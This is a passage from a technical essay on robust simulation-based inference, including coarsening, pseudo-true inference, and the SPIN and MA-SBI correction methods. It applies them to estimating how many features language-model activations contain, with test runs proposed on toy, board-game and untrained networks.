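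Miller and Dunson demonstrate this on mixtures of skewed groups, using a model that assumes normal ones, and show that the inferred number of groups becomes robust to the wrong shape. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses the same power likelihood to group cells, because real cell populations rarely have the assumed shape and the huge samples make ordinary inference especially sensitive to the mismatch. Cai and colleagues, who proved that counts diverge, list coarsening among several possible remedies but say that its connection to their result needs more study.

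Coarsening would remove real features along with false ones. If the data count as at most 100,000 inputs, a feature that fires once in a million inputs has almost no influence, whether it is real or compensates for an error. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore acts as a minimum firing rate, and it would be reasonable to report $N(q)$ only for values of $q$ well above $1/\alpha$. The power likelihood also needs a likelihood, which the simulator lacks, but ABC with a fixed tolerance already gives a kind of coarsened posterior.

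### Accepting a wrong simulator

Tomaselli and colleagues infer the pseudo-true value, which they define as the setting whose simulated distribution is closest to the real one under a robust discrepancy such as the Hellinger distance. They test relative fit, keeping the settings that don't fit significantly worse than a good reference setting, rather than testing whether each setting is true. The resulting sets contain the pseudo-true value at the stated rate even if the simulator is wrong.

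This gives 95% intervals with valid coverage for the best-fitting $N$, but those intervals may exclude the actual number of features. The theory also assumes independent observations, while a layer's activations all depend on the same unknown directions.

They also suggest making the model more flexible by exponential tilting:

$$p_{\theta,\beta}(y)\propto p_\theta(y)\,e^{\beta^{\top}T(y)}.$$

The extra parameters $\beta$ can shift the distribution of chosen quantities $T(y)$, such as the length of an activation. But if $T$ depends on the same properties of the data as $N$ does, $\beta$ can account for effects that should be attributed to $N$.

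### Learning the correction from real data

Recent methods try to learn how real data differ from simulations. With many real data sets, one could train a network to transform the statistics so that the real and simulated distributions match. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* that such a transformation can still lose or scramble the information about the parameters. For example, if $N$ has a log-uniform distribution between 1,000 and a million, replacing every $N$ with $10^9/N$ leaves the distribution unchanged but gives the wrong value for almost every layer.

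Their method, SPIN, learns one translation $G_{sr}$ from simulated to real data and another, $G_{rs}$, back again. Besides matching the distributions, it requires that the parameter remain recoverable after a round trip:

$$\mathcal L_{\rm info}=E\big[-\log q\big(\theta\mid G_{rs}(G_{sr}(x))\big)\big].$$

To analyse real data, practitioners apply $G_{rs}$ to it and pass the result to the posterior network. SPIN doesn't require real data with known parameters. In tests on a damped pendulum, a wind tunnel and an optical device, it improved the posteriors more consistently than two methods that only match distributions. The gains grew as the simulator became less accurate.

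The round trip still can't rule out every scrambling, because if both translations reverse the order of $N$, the errors cancel and the loss is low. SPIN also penalises unnecessary changes, which makes such a reversal less likely. But the guarantee assumes that the translated simulations match the real data jointly with their parameters, and nobody can check that without labels.

MA-SBI, by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, uses side information $z$, such as a text describing the conditions of an experiment. It predicts the simulator's error from $z$ and subtracts it before inference:

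$$\tilde q(\theta\mid y,z)=\hat q\big(\theta\mid y-\hat\delta(z)\big).$$

How much this can help depends on how well $z$ predicts the error $\delta$. If the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, the variance that $z$ can explain is at most $2\tau^2$ times the mutual information between $\delta$ and $z$. On a model of human decision times, MA-SBI recovered essentially all of the accuracy lost to misspecification, while RoPE, which uses real data with known parameters, recovered 80%. RoPE did better on an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting.

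The two new methods, SPIN and MA-SBI, are currently a poor fit for activations. SPIN would need hundreds of layers of the same width, because each whole layer is a single observation. MA-SBI learns its correction from real data paired with simulations run under the same conditions, or at least from matched distributions for each kind of condition. To run a matching simulation for a real layer, we would already have to know its $\theta$.

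### What a robust fit can hide

A mismatch between real and simulated data is evidence about how the simulator is wrong, and most of these remedies may discard it. For example, a researcher who drops the kurtosis gets a good fit but may never learn that features are correlated. Statistics learned with an MMD penalty are worse in this respect, because the training actively removes differences between real and simulated data, including those a later check could have detected.

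The objection is weaker for adjustment parameters, which record the mismatch instead of removing it. It is also much weaker if one reports an ordinary fit alongside the robust one. If the two fits give a similar $N(q)$, the mismatch probably doesn't matter for the count. If they differ, one should improve the simulator before trusting either.

### A procedure for activations

No one has tested the following procedure, but each step uses a method described above or in earlier sections.

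1. **Prepare the data.** Record activations from many separate documents. Remove massive activations and the few dominant directions, and apply the same steps to every simulated data set.
2. **Choose the statistics to fit.** Use the mean squared length, the participation ratio, the kurtosis along random directions and the scaled cubed dot product. Add several quantiles of the activation lengths and two or three SAE statistics from a single width, such as reconstruction error and the spread of co-firing ratios. There should be more statistics than parameters.
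3. **Set other statistics aside.** Good candidates are the SAE error at a width four times as large, the kurtosis of ICA components, and the share of the SAE's error that linear regression can predict. Keep at least one of them for a final check.
4. **Run the prior predictive checks.** If the real statistics lie outside the simulated range, singly or in combination, extend the simulator before fitting it.
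5. **Fit twice.** Run an ordinary fit and one with adjustment parameters. Note which parameters move away from their prior and whether $N(q)$ changes.
6. **Check the held-out statistics.** Simulate from the posterior, train SAEs on the results, and compare them with the real layer.
7. **Extend the simulator.** Make one change at a time, guided by the mismatch, and go back to step 4.
8. **Run the final check** on the statistic that no earlier step used.

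For step 7, the most likely mismatches suggest different changes:

| Mismatch | Change to try |
|---|---|
| The real SAE error levels off at a higher value as width grows | Add dense Gaussian noise, with its share of the variance as a new parameter |
| A few directions hold more variance than any setting allows | Add a few dense, skewed components, or remove more directions |
| The real SAE error keeps falling with width after the simulated error has levelled off | Add features that vary along a circle |
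| ICA components have higher kurtosis than simulated ones | Let mean strength vary between features |
| Neighbouring inputs share more latents than distant ones | Add a topic that persists through each document |

The same mismatch can have more than one cause. For example, a falling SAE error could also come from rare features, so one should look for direct evidence of circles before adding them to the simulator. If several latents have decoder directions in the same plane, a true circle should fill the positions between them, while separate features should leave gaps.

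Once a researcher has used the step 6 check to change the simulator, the check is no longer held out, so step 8 needs a fresh statistic. Otherwise, the researcher could keep extending the simulator until it passed by chance.

Practitioners can reasonably stop revising the simulator when the remaining mismatches are small and further changes move $N(q)$ by less than the width of its posterior. They should also stop if two extensions fit about equally well but give very different counts, and report both counts with an explanation of why they differ.

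### Rehearsals on known networks

Before applying the procedure to a language model, one could try it on networks whose features are at least partly known.

#### Toy networks

Toy networks like those Elhage and colleagues trained are the best place to start, because the experimenter supplies the features. One would draw $N$, L0 and the other settings from a prior, train a network for each draw, and run the inference on its hidden layer. The simulator would use random directions, as in the first proposed version, so this tests whether the estimate stays accurate despite a realistic error in the geometry. The target is the number of features that have a direction in the trained network, which can be smaller than the number in the data.

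If the 90% intervals are calibrated, about 18 of the intervals for 20 such networks should contain the right count, and 15 or fewer would contain it only about 4% of the time. A failure limited to networks with many opposite pairs would suggest a problem with the cubed dot product, because opposite features cancel in it. A failure limited to features with realistic correlations, such as the words that Prieto and colleagues used, would suggest that the simulator's random correlations are too simple. In either case, the held-out checks should have detected the problem. If they didn't, practitioners shouldn't rely on them for a language model.

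#### Chess and Othello models

Models trained to predict moves in board games are a more realistic test. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Karvonen and colleagues (2024) checked whether SAEs recovered the state of the board. Two scores, each with a maximum of 1, measured how well single latents matched board properties and how well latents could rebuild the board:

| Method, on chess | Matching properties | Rebuilding the board |
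|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a randomly initialised model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes show that the trained model represents almost all of the tested board properties, which gives a partial list of its features. Chess has 736 possible combinations of piece type and square, of which at most 32 are true at once. If the posterior for $N$ lay well below 736, either the inference would be merging features or the model would be representing the board in some other way. An estimate far above 736 would prove little, because the model may also represent openings, threats and players' skill.

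Changing the known number would be more informative. One could train Othello models on 6×6 and 8×8 boards, which have 108 and 192 combinations of a square and its state. If the estimated $N$ didn't rise with board size, it would be hard to argue that the method counts features.

At layer 1 of the chess model, SAEs seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52, but the score fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues ignored pieces on their starting squares. The latents had mostly captured what one can guess without following the game, so the rehearsal should use layers where probes find board information that one can't guess this way.

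#### Randomly initialised networks

An untrained network can still have features. In an untrained language model that doesn't add position vectors, the first layer gives each token its own random vector. We therefore know exactly how to describe this layer. It has one feature per token, exactly one feature fires on each input, and counting tokens in the text gives the firing rates.

The proposed simulator would probably fail this test, because its trees fire independently of one another and no setting makes exactly one feature fire on every input. The random vectors all have nearly the same length, so the kurtosis is close to zero, and the formulas for independent features would give a very large L0 and a tiny $N$. The diagnostics should show a clear mismatch, and the researcher should be able to trace it to the missing exclusivity.

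In later layers, practitioners compare the trained network with an untrained copy that reads the same text. If the posteriors for $N$ are similar, the estimate probably reflects the text and the architecture more than anything the network learned. If they differ, training has changed the statistics that the method uses, but not necessarily by changing the number of features, since training also creates massive activations.

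A last control uses a random linear layer with Gaussian inputs. Its activations are exactly Gaussian and contain no information about the number of features. The procedure should return a wide posterior for $N$ that moves with the upper limit of the prior. If it returns a narrow interval instead, the simulator's assumptions produced it.
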